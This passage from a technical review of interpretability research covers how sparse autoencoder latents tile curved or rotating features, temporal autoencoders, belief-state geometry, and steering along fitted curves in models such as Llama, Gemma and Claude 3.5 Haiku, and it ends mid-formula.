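A handover is weak evidence of rotation, because one feature can also fade out while a separate one fades in. If the activation moved in a straight line from A's direction to B's, the two coefficients would add up to 1 throughout. On the circle they add up to 1.07 at tokens 1 and 2, a difference that noise or an L1 penalty could easily hide. If the activation turned by 45 degrees per token, there would be no fading, and the output would look like a list of eight unrelated items. Smooth data can also appear to rotate when nothing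 is rotating.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for this kind of switching. Suppose activations lie on a smooth manifold with m dimensions at some point, and the autoencoder may use K latents at a time. If K is no larger than m and the error is low, some nearby points must have different active latents. (When K equals m, the manifold also has to curve, since a single latent can follow a straight ray.) For a circle, m is 1, so the condition applies only when one latent is active. But the table shows that switching also occurs with two, because no pair of non-negative latents can reconstruct the whole circle.

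### Position stored as magnitude

Sequences provided an early counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep all their memory in one hidden state. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size learned the task, with accuracies from 95% for the smallest to 100%.

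The researchers first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace. They tested this by learning a rotation of the hidden state, assigning the rotated dimensions to positions, and swapping one position's dimensions with those from another sequence. If the guess was right, the network would repeat the sequence with only the symbol at that position changed. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

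Neither worked for the smallest networks, whose gates closed gradually as the sequence went on. This suggested that the networks stored each symbol at a different scale, with position given by magnitude instead of direction. To test that, the researchers learned one vector E per symbol and changed the symbol at position j by adding

s_j · (E_new − E_old)

to the hidden state, where the scale s_j follows a learned formula that is mostly an exponential in j. The share of sequences that came out as intended was:

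| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last column alone is not conclusive, because the scaling intervention also works on large networks that do have a subspace per position. The evidence is stronger for the small networks, where the linear interventions fail. Ordinary probes also failed to read the sequence from the 64-unit network's state, but probes that removed one symbol before reading the next succeeded. The network itself would have to read such a state in the same way. Csordás and colleagues call these states "onion representations".

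The code may not rely on magnitude alone. The intervention uses a separate scale for each channel of the hidden state, so a symbol's direction can shift slightly with position. A single scale shared by all channels would have been a stricter test.

A pure magnitude code represents a symbol's position by the scale of its direction. If positions 1, 2 and 3 have scales 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the sequence "c a c" is stored as 1.25 times the direction for c plus 0.5 times the direction for a. A sparse autoencoder with one latent per symbol can reconstruct this exactly, and the coefficient of 1.25 shows that c was in positions 1 and 3. But an analyst who looks only at when the latent fires would label it "contains c" and miss the positions. Although the features still combine by addition, Olah's other condition fails, because a larger coefficient indicates a different position rather than more of c. Thresholds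 would also erase the later positions first, since their coefficients are the smallest.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test this. Later work on recurrent networks has studied other mechanisms. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports that Torre and colleagues (2025) found continuous mechanisms in recurrent networks that imitate random switching between discrete states. The 2024 result remains a counterexample to the claim that networks use only directions, but it comes from very small networks on a task that suits this kind of storage.

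### Independence over time

Lubana and colleagues restate the shuffling argument in terms of probability. Minimising squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable coefficients under a prior, and because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Under this prior, the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token, and the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout the text.

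The independence assumption is weaker than it sounds, because a prior doesn't determine the outcome. If neighbouring activations are similar, an accurate autoencoder will give them similar coefficients, even though the loss doesn't reward this. The assumption about the number of active latents matters more, at least for TopK, which allows exactly k latents at every token.

Language-model activations don't fit this prior. Lubana and colleagues measured activations from two language models on ordinary text. The activations' intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position, while it stayed almost flat in artificial data whose statistics don't change over time. Correlations between tokens also depended on the tokens' position in the text. The preceding 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, 500 random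 directions would account for about 22%, but the remainder is still a large dependence on context.

The rise in dimension does not imply curvature, because a text that keeps introducing new topics would need more directions as it went on, even if every feature were atomic.

### Splitting the predictable from the new

To make use of this dependence, Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis. It writes each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a new part, both built from the same dictionary:

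1. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and mixes the earlier ones into a prediction.
2. The method subtracts this prediction from the current activation.
3. A standard sparse encoder represents whatever is left.

Only the new part has to be sparse. The method uses the current activation to decide which earlier activations to mix, so its "prediction" is not a forecast in the usual sense.

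The method was trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best standard autoencoder. The predictable codes followed the slow changes in a text. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, they scored 0.75 against the slowly varying half of the signal, while standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were similar for tokens within the same event but not across events. In conversations, they traced a smooth path, with separate regions for the user and the assistant, while standard codes moved erratically.

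Some of this smoothness is built in, because a weighted average of earlier activations changes slowly whatever the activations are. The fairest comparison would be with standard coefficients averaged over the same stretch of text. On web text, the predictable part makes up around 80% of the reconstruction's size but explains only 17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explains 66%. A constant offset shared by all tokens would produce a similar imbalance, so the predictable part may hold less information about the text than its size suggests.

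One experiment is harder to explain by averaging. In it, Gemma read a 500-token random walk on a small graph whose nodes were everyday words, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the sequence. A two-dimensional plot of the predictable codes recovered the graph's layout, while standard codes showed it only partly. The researchers then replaced the last token's representation with that of another node. With the predictable codes, the model's next-word predictions changed to match the new node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes. No other code achieved this. The success rate is modest, but the result suggests that standard latents break up structure the model built from word order.

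Lubana and colleagues conclude that features are better viewed as low-dimensional manifolds that evolve over time. Their results support a narrower claim, that neighbouring activations have a lot in common that standard training doesn't use. The advantage may also depend on the layer. In a late layer of a Llama model, the new part took over most of the reconstruction, and Lubana and colleagues concede that standard autoencoders may have the right assumptions for such layers.

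### Rewarding latents that persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, make a smaller change. They reserve 20% of the latents for slowly changing content, such as the topic, and train these to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. An extra loss term encourages these latents to have similar coefficients on adjacent tokens and different coefficients on tokens from other texts. The second condition is needed because latents that never changed would also meet the first.

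This only partly avoids the shuffling argument. Training shuffles pairs of adjacent tokens instead of single tokens, so the loss depends on which tokens are neighbours. But swapping the two members of every pair leaves the extra term unchanged, so it can't distinguish a clockwise rotation from an anticlockwise one. After training, the encoder still processes one activation at a time, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis requires the earlier activations to compute its codes.

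The extra term should change how an autoencoder tiles a rotation. With 15 degrees per token and ideal coefficients, the cosine similarity between the codes of successive tokens is

- at most 0.5 for 24 tiles;
- between 0.82 and 0.96 for eight tiles;
- about 0.97 or 0.98 for four latents along two axes.

Rewarding similarity would therefore push the reserved latents away from narrow tiles and towards capture, though the reward for differing from other texts would have the opposite effect. This prediction comes from a calculation for a bare circle, and nobody seems to have tested it on a known circular feature.

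On real text, the reserved latents became smoother. In Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues measured the largest change in each active latent between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation. The average was 0.10 for the reserved latents, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka autoencoder. But over the whole dictionary the average was 0.13, the same as for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. The method seems to sort smooth and jumpy latents into separate groups without making the dictionary smoother overall. This sorting is still useful. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, the most active latents changed clearly at the joins, and probes identified the topic more accurately from this dictionary than from the others.

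### Running estimates of a hidden state

A more precise kind of trajectory appears when a model has to infer something it can't observe. Suppose a process moves at random between four hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. An ideal observer keeps a belief b, a list of four probabilities that add up to 1, and updates it after seeing token v:

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) · E(i, v) · T(i, j)

Here E(i, v) is the chance that state i emits v, and T(i, j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j. Every belief is a point in a tetrahedron with one corner per state, and a text traces a path through it. According to X, Shai and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that transformers trained on such processes represent this geometry in their activations.

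Every point in a tetrahedron is a weighted average of its corners, so four latents pointing at the corners could represent every belief exactly, with the probabilities as coefficients. An L1 penalty would still favour splitting the tetrahedron among more latents. If the corners lie along perpendicular directions of length 1, complete uncertainty has a penalty of 1 with the corner latents but only 0.5 with a dedicated latent for "could be any of the four". An autoencoder may therefore learn a separate feature for uncertainty even though the model stores only a mixture of the four corners.

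In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of estimate in Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose language model. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number matched that bell curve. Activations for lists with means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve, and those for lists with different spreads lay along another.

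The researchers then switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 more tokens to return to normal. The activations therefore left the curve of means, where settled beliefs lie, and passed through a region of high uncertainty on the way from one belief to the other.

It is less clear that the model passed through a continuous range of beliefs, because mixing two fixed hypotheses would also widen the spread. With 90% weight on the bell curve around 700 and 10% on the one around 300, the mean is 660 and the standard deviation rises from 100 to 156. The observations of settled beliefs are better evidence of a curve. The researchers trained classifiers for nine different means. Each worked only for nearby values, and they could interpolate a classifier for a mean they had left out from its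 neighbours. Each classifier covers part of the curve, much as a sparse autoencoder's latents might, but the classifiers were trained with labels and latents are not.

### Autoencoders on small transformers

X tested a sparse autoencoder directly on activations from models of a hidden process. The models were two-layer transformers with 64 dimensions, trained on sequences from a four-state process with six visible tokens. In the easy setting, each token was a good clue to the current state, and in the hard setting it was a poor one. X grouped the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and counted how often one cluster followed another. The score is the divergence between these counts and the true transition probabilities, so lower is better:

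| Setting | Raw activations | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained transformer | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

The autoencoder made the estimates worse in the medium and hard settings, but the hard setting is uninformative because even the raw activations do no better than random states. In the easy setting, an untrained transformer does almost as well as a trained one, so the score mostly reflects the visible tokens. The remaining evidence is from the medium setting, where the autoencoder lowered the score by 0.037. This autoencoder had only 128 latents and trained for two passes over 480 sequences of 40 tokens, so the result may not hold for stronger autoencoders.

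The score also favours isolated states because it sorts every activation into one of four clusters, so a good continuous representation of belief could score badly. When X used a linear probe instead, the probe recovered the beliefs well in all three settings, but it did about as well on untrained transformers. Probe results therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained network before they count as evidence of something the model learned.

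*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports another negative result. Xu trained small transformers to find marked numbers in a sequence and add them modulo 8 or 16. Of several hundred latents, three to five correlated strongly with the number or position of the markers. Setting these latents to zero barely changed the model's accuracy, and Xu concluded that the computation was spread across a low-dimensional manifold.

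The ablation doesn't establish that, because the latents Xu removed tracked the markers, not the running total, and other latents may have held the total. Under dilution, removing a few latents would also have little effect. The "execution manifold" in the title is a separate finding about the path of the network's weights during training, not the path of activations across tokens. The weights stayed mostly within three or four dimensions.

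Most of the evidence on order across tokens comes from models with about two billion parameters or fewer, often far fewer. None of these studies applied a sparse autoencoder to a rotation whose speed and direction the researchers knew, even in a small model.

### Layers and denoising steps

Activations also form a sequence from layer to layer while a model processes a single token. The evidence here comes from larger models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, but it doesn't involve sparse autoencoders. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes detectors trained to pick the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from a model's activations. On one benchmark, a detector given a single layer's activations was right 68.6% of the time, and one given only the changes between layers was right 62.2% of the time. On benchmarks they hadn't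 been trained on, detectors that combined the changes with a rough location did better than either. A dictionary for one layer gives the location but not the change, so it may miss part of this signal. But the detectors learned from labelled answers, and the results don't show that the path is a curve or a rotation.

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it over many steps, which produces another kind of sequence. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from six steps into one long vector and trained an autoencoder on it. Each latent then stands for a whole path across those steps. The shuffling argument doesn't apply here, because shuffling the steps within each image would change the vectors.

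Much of each step is predictable from the one before, so the researchers fitted a linear predictor between neighbouring steps and trained the autoencoder only on what remained unpredicted. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this autoencoder explained 31% of the variance in these unpredicted changes, compared with 18% for one trained on the raw paths. But it explained less of the variance in the raw activations, 47% compared with 58%.

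Joining the steps would make the direction of a rotation visible, but latents would still have to tile a circle. A path that starts at angle a and turns by a fixed amount at each step is a weighted sum of two fixed paths, with weights cos a and sin a, so the paths for all starting angles form a circle in the space of long vectors. Clockwise and anticlockwise paths generally lie in different planes, so they could have separate latents. The linear predictor could predict a steady rotation in one direction perfectly from the previous step. After the first step, nothing would remain for the latents to represent, and an analyst would have to look for the rotation in the predictor.

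## Interventions: whether the model uses the curve or separate points

A model may not use a curve that appears in its activations. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but can't do weekday arithmetic, and the months form a circle in word embeddings because of which words occur together. Researchers test whether the model uses a curve by steering, which means changing an activation while the model is running and watching how the output changes.

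### What each kind of steering predicts

Suppose an activation represents Monday and a researcher wants to steer it to Thursday. They could move it along a curve fitted through the days in between, move it in a straight line, or turn up the Thursday latent. The table shows the expected answers, calculated directly, for two extreme arrangements of the days.

| Steering from Monday to Thursday | Flat circle, read by angle | Seven perpendicular directions, one detector each |
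|---|---|---|
| Along a fitted curve | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday |
| In a straight line | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, with less certainty | Thursday, with nothing in between |
| Thursday latent turned up | Tuesday, Wednesday, then Thursday for good | Thursday, with nothing in between |

If the days lie on a flat circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the center, but its angle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the days have perpendicular directions, the midpoint is an equal mixture of Monday and Thursday and contains no Tuesday.

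The top row is the same for both arrangements because the fitted curve is built to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Answers that change in order along such a curve therefore don't show that the model reads a position on it. The straight line mainly tests how many dimensions the days occupy, because seven detectors in one plane would behave like the flat circle, and a curve with strong ripples would behave more like perpendicular directions.

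A better test, as Olah suggested, is to look at positions between known values. If a model uses a continuous position, it should produce an output that suits the new position, whereas separate detectors can only mix the outputs for the neighbouring values. Weekdays are a poor test of this because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a language model using a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and work out whether the next word fits. Its input is a list of token numbers, which don't give the tokens' lengths. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted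 new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

The researchers began with latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents tracked the character count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and latents for higher counts had wider ranges. For most counts, two latents were active at once. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and these averages formed a twisting curve with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

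If the model stored the count along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the highest counts would need very large activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The rippled curve is a compromise between the two. Although the counts lie on a curve, a linear regression predicts them with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a line.

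The curve also allows a comparison that a line doesn't. An attention head chooses which earlier token to read by taking the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier one. Here the current token carries the count i, and the newline token before it carries the width k of the previous line. In the simplest case, both lie on a circle, at angles ωi and ωk. If the head's weights rotate the count by ωε, the dot product is

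cos(ω(k − i − ε))

which is largest when k = i + ε. The head then attends to the newline when the current line is ε characters short of its full width, whatever the width is. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which only rises as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights twist the count curve in this way. One such head produces similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset. Their outputs add up to another curve, which represents the number of characters remaining. Late in the network, this number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't.

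To test whether Haiku uses the count curve, the researchers removed the curve's subspace from an early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the count on a 42-character line where the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit, by subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for another. Doing this within the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

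Another test changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction substantially came mostly from code. These results support the role of the heads but provide little evidence about the shape of the curve.

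The substitutions show that the six-dimensional subspace matters. They don't show that Haiku treats the count as continuous, because each one moved the activation to the average for a whole number of characters. The best evidence that the model uses the curve's shape is the twist, a single rotation that shifts every count by roughly the same offset, found in the heads' weights rather than by intervention. If the counts were 150 unrelated directions, the head would have to learn a separate match for each one.

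### Two descriptions of one mechanism

The same comparison can be written as a rotation of one curve or as a table of weights between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues regard these as dual descriptions with different drawbacks, and they don't conclude that the latents are wrong.

The latents break a simple operation into many small pieces and interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Describing the operation with the curve removes much of this complexity, but finding the curve takes a lot of research time. It was feasible here because the researchers knew which number to plot, but many concepts have no obvious number.

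The team still needed the latents to find the mechanism. They had first tried probes and patching without them and failed, partly because they didn't expect the model to store the line width only on newline tokens. But the latents were also confusing, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on the artificial text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, also found latents tuned to positions in a line, and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

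Dictionaries of different sizes tiled the count curve in much the same way, although some latents split further by line width. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line determines where the tiles fall. The similarity across sizes is evidence against the worry that a curve will take more and more latents as a dictionary grows. It also weakens the argument that latents must be atomic if they recur across dictionary sizes, since similar latents recur here on a known curve.

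### Numbers on a helix

Arithmetic offers a similar case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with the weights

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this would be an ordinary helix. To test the fit, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's fitted activation for the correct number, a. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for its first nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random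 order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit every arrangement.

The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the models probably use additional structure for those tasks. For addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last token, middle layers combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that into an answer. The middle layers could do this with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step in the model.

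Whole numbers fall on only a few points of most of these circles: two for T = 2, five for T = 5 and ten for T = 10. A circle with ten points could also be ten separate features, one for each last digit, arranged in order. The order matters for adding by rotation, but the experiments don't show what the model would do with a position between two digits.

### A month circle that the addition bypasses

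*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14 and turning 14 back into February. Although the model has a circle for the months, it does not get the answer by moving six places around it.

They located the calculation by learning subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. For months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, the model combined its two inputs at the last token in layer 18. Information about the answer appeared immediately afterwards, but probes couldn't reliably detect a circle representing it until layers 22 to 25.

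Swapping activations between tasks provided more direct evidence. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February". In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps in this direction produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. After a swap, the model also gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle.

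The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero only reduced it to 86%. The neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the model does calculate with circles, but those circles are for decimal numbers. The weekday interventions described earlier are compatible with this because they changed the starting day before any addition took place.

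Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the number circles to ten times their natural size to get the predicted answers when steering along them, which weakens the evidence for the circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a company post about the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The researchers also didn't study how the model turns 14 back into February.

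### Steering along curves

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by moving its activations in straight lines from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The output changed smoothly, but because the path was straight, the experiment doesn't test the curve between the averages. Two separate detectors would also give a smooth change, because the mixture of the two values shifts gradually along the line.

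Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They used the same model and asked it questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations between every pair of answers in 50 steps.

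Along the curve, probability passed through the answers in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between distant answers, which the researchers call "teleportation", and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the answers. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they used the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

between the steered probabilities p and the closest point q on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. Added up along the path, this distance was 2.8 times as large for straight lines on average.

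Separate detectors would also produce the orderly answers along the curve. The jumps are more informative because a flat circle read by angle would not produce them. They suggest that the answers spread over many dimensions, as they would on a strongly rippled curve or with nearly perpendicular directions. It would be fairer to compare the fitted curve with a path of straight segments through the intermediate averages than with a single line that skips them.

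Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a smooth path through the model's normal output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting activation path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search didn't use the fitted curve, so this is better evidence that the curve and the outputs are connected. However, layer 28 is near the end of Llama's 32 layers and well after the addition in layer 18, so the result is mainly about how the model represents an answer it has already computed.

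Two experiments used quantities for which every intermediate value is meaningful. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. When they steered the car's position along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, it became blurred or seemed to be in several places. Sarfati and colleagues, in their study of number lists, steered Llama between bell curves with means of 300 and 700. Steering along a straight line gave predictions far from any bell curve with the right spread, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. These results are stronger evidence for continuous structure than the weekday results, although both curves were fitted through averages for intermediate values.

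*Curveball Steering* (2026) found that curved steering helped most where the activations were strongly curved. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) explicitly doesn't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, because its data for each task form a finite set of clusters, from a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each.

### Positions that act like states

The clearest contrary case comes from a model of 3D shapes, where position is continuous in the data. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents on Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a 3D object into a set of vectors, each tied to a point on the object's surface. Although three numbers would be enough to give a point's position, most latents fired in stripes along one axis, and some fired in several separate stripes.

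Miao and colleagues then turned latents down gradually. Parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere without sliding across the space between. When they replaced one latent with another that covered a different stripe, the parts moved to the new region and kept their shape. They repeated the gradual removal for 16 latents in each of 53,000 objects, about 848,000 ablations. The reconstruction error tended to follow an S-shaped curve, rising sharply at some point. The researchers conclude that the network approximates a set of discrete states.

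The sharp rise is some evidence that the decoder treats these latents as on/off switches. But removing a latent wouldn't move the activation along a curve even if there were one. On a tiled circle, turning down the only active latent moves the activation straight towards the centre. To move it around the circle, a researcher would have to turn one latent down while turning its neighbour up. The decoder also classifies each location as inside or outside the object, which could produce sudden changes even from a smooth code.

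Tiles on a circle would also produce the repeated stripes if position went around the circle several times along the axis. Such circles are plausible because Dora-VAE receives coordinates through a positional encoding, which normally consists of waves of several frequencies. The experiment shows that latents for a continuous quantity can behave like states when researchers remove them one at a time, but those latents could still jointly represent a continuous code.

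### Turning up one latent by different amounts

Researchers usually label a latent from the texts on which it fires most strongly, then check the label by steering with that latent at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, steered with several latents together and compared the results with those from random directions.

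One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning text in which the model points out that it is an AI. The model normally produced such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the latent's direction at about a third of the average activation's length replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared completely. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a similar latent's direction switched the model from disclaimers to a collective "we", and those answers were coherent. So the label describes when the latent is active in normal text but doesn't reliably predict what its direction does at other strengths. A planned check of the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen found no other coherent switches. The researchers don't conclude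 that such switches are rare, because Qwen's answers were already becoming incoherent at the strengths that changed their style.

Steering with several latents together also had effects that steering with each one alone did not. Suppressing any one of three nearly perpendicular latents left recipes and instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same setting filled some of these answers with placeholder text. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount. The size of the distortion alone therefore doesn't explain the damage.

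Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable because, if a latent covers one patch of a curve, turning it up pushes the activation off the curve. The results for Qwen and Gemma fit this explanation, but pushing an isolated feature far beyond its normal strength could produce the same results. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't map a curve for self-disclaimers, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

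## Recovering shapes by grouping latents or by training other models

If a dictionary splits a curve across many latents, an analyst can try to work out afterwards which latents belong together. Alternatively, the analyst can train a different kind of model, whose basic units are shapes or regions instead of directions.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. If eight latents are spaced evenly around a circle, each has a cosine of 0.71 with its neighbours, so a method that links nearest neighbours will group all eight. But four latents pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes can cover the same circle, and the method would not group them because the cosine between any two is 0 or −1. Latents can also have similar directions without forming a curve. For example, the directions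 of twelve separate month latents would cluster if they all contained the same "month" atom, as the atomic theory allows.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they fire. Simple counts of how often two latents fire together are misleading, because some latents fire on almost everything and because separate concepts often turn up in the same text, as hot weather and July do. To allow for this, they use the same Ising model that they use to define capture, shattering and dilution. It gives each pattern s of latents that are on (1) or off (−1) a probability

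p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between latents i and j. They then run Louvain, a standard algorithm for finding tightly connected communities in a network, on the absolute values of the couplings. They keep a community if PCA shows that its coefficients vary mainly in a few dimensions.

Each coupling controls for all the other latents. If the latents for hot weather and July fire together only because both accompany a latent for summer, the coupling between them should therefore be zero. Strictly, this is guaranteed only if every on-off pattern is possible, and TopK rules out any pattern with more than k latents on.

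The procedure ignores the sign of the couplings because latents for one manifold can have mostly positive couplings (capture), mostly negative ones (shattering) or a mixture (dilution). This means that latents can form a community just by excluding one another. Latents for Hebrew, Thai and Russian rarely fire on the same token, so they could end up in one group even if no curve connects them. The PCA check has to catch such cases, but it is not well suited to this. If eight latents tile a circle with the exact two-latent code, the top two components hold only 43% of the variance in their coefficients. Seven equally common weekday latents that never fire together would give 33%, which is not much lower. The check works much better when the tiles overlap heavily. If each coefficient follows the positive half of a cosine, the top two components hold 84%. It would be safer to apply PCA to the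 reconstructions, as Engels and colleagues did, because these lie in the circle's plane whichever code is used.

### How well the grouping works

On the benchmark of 48 artificial shapes, the groups from the Ising model reproduced all eight types of shape. The test on Llama was much smaller. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and compared every pair in five ways:

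- the cosine between decoder directions;
- the correlation between coefficients;
- the probability that one latent fires given that the other does;
- pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two latents fire together than chance would predict;
- the Ising coupling.

A good measure should give strong links within each set of three and weak links between sets. The Ising couplings and conditional probabilities separated the sets most clearly, while the cosines and correlations did not separate them.

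Nine latents are too few to rank five measures, since they give only nine pairs within sets and 27 between them. The conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model and is far simpler, so this test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model. Every latent in the test belonged to one of three known shapes, whereas in a real search researchers would have to reject thousands that may belong to none. The selection of latents may also have put the cosine at a disadvantage. If the researchers used the greedy procedure from their restricted R², they chose each latent to explain what the previous ones had left over, which favours directions that are far apart.

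Bhalla and colleagues then ran the procedure on a BatchTopK dictionary of 32,768 latents without specifying the concepts in advance. It returned separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias, three of the nine concepts in their survey. Another group, which they hadn't looked for, tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this as a way to generate hypotheses. They don't report the total number of groups or how many looked like shapes, so it is unclear how often the procedure is right.

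They call this kind of grouping a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings, and the groups can only be as good as the tiling. Dilution, the regime in which they place real autoencoders, is the hardest case because its mixed couplings don't form clear communities.

### Latents that respond to squares

A bilinear autoencoder learns multidimensional units during training, so the analyst doesn't have to group latents afterwards. In the version designed by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, each latent computes a quadratic function of the activation,

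zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

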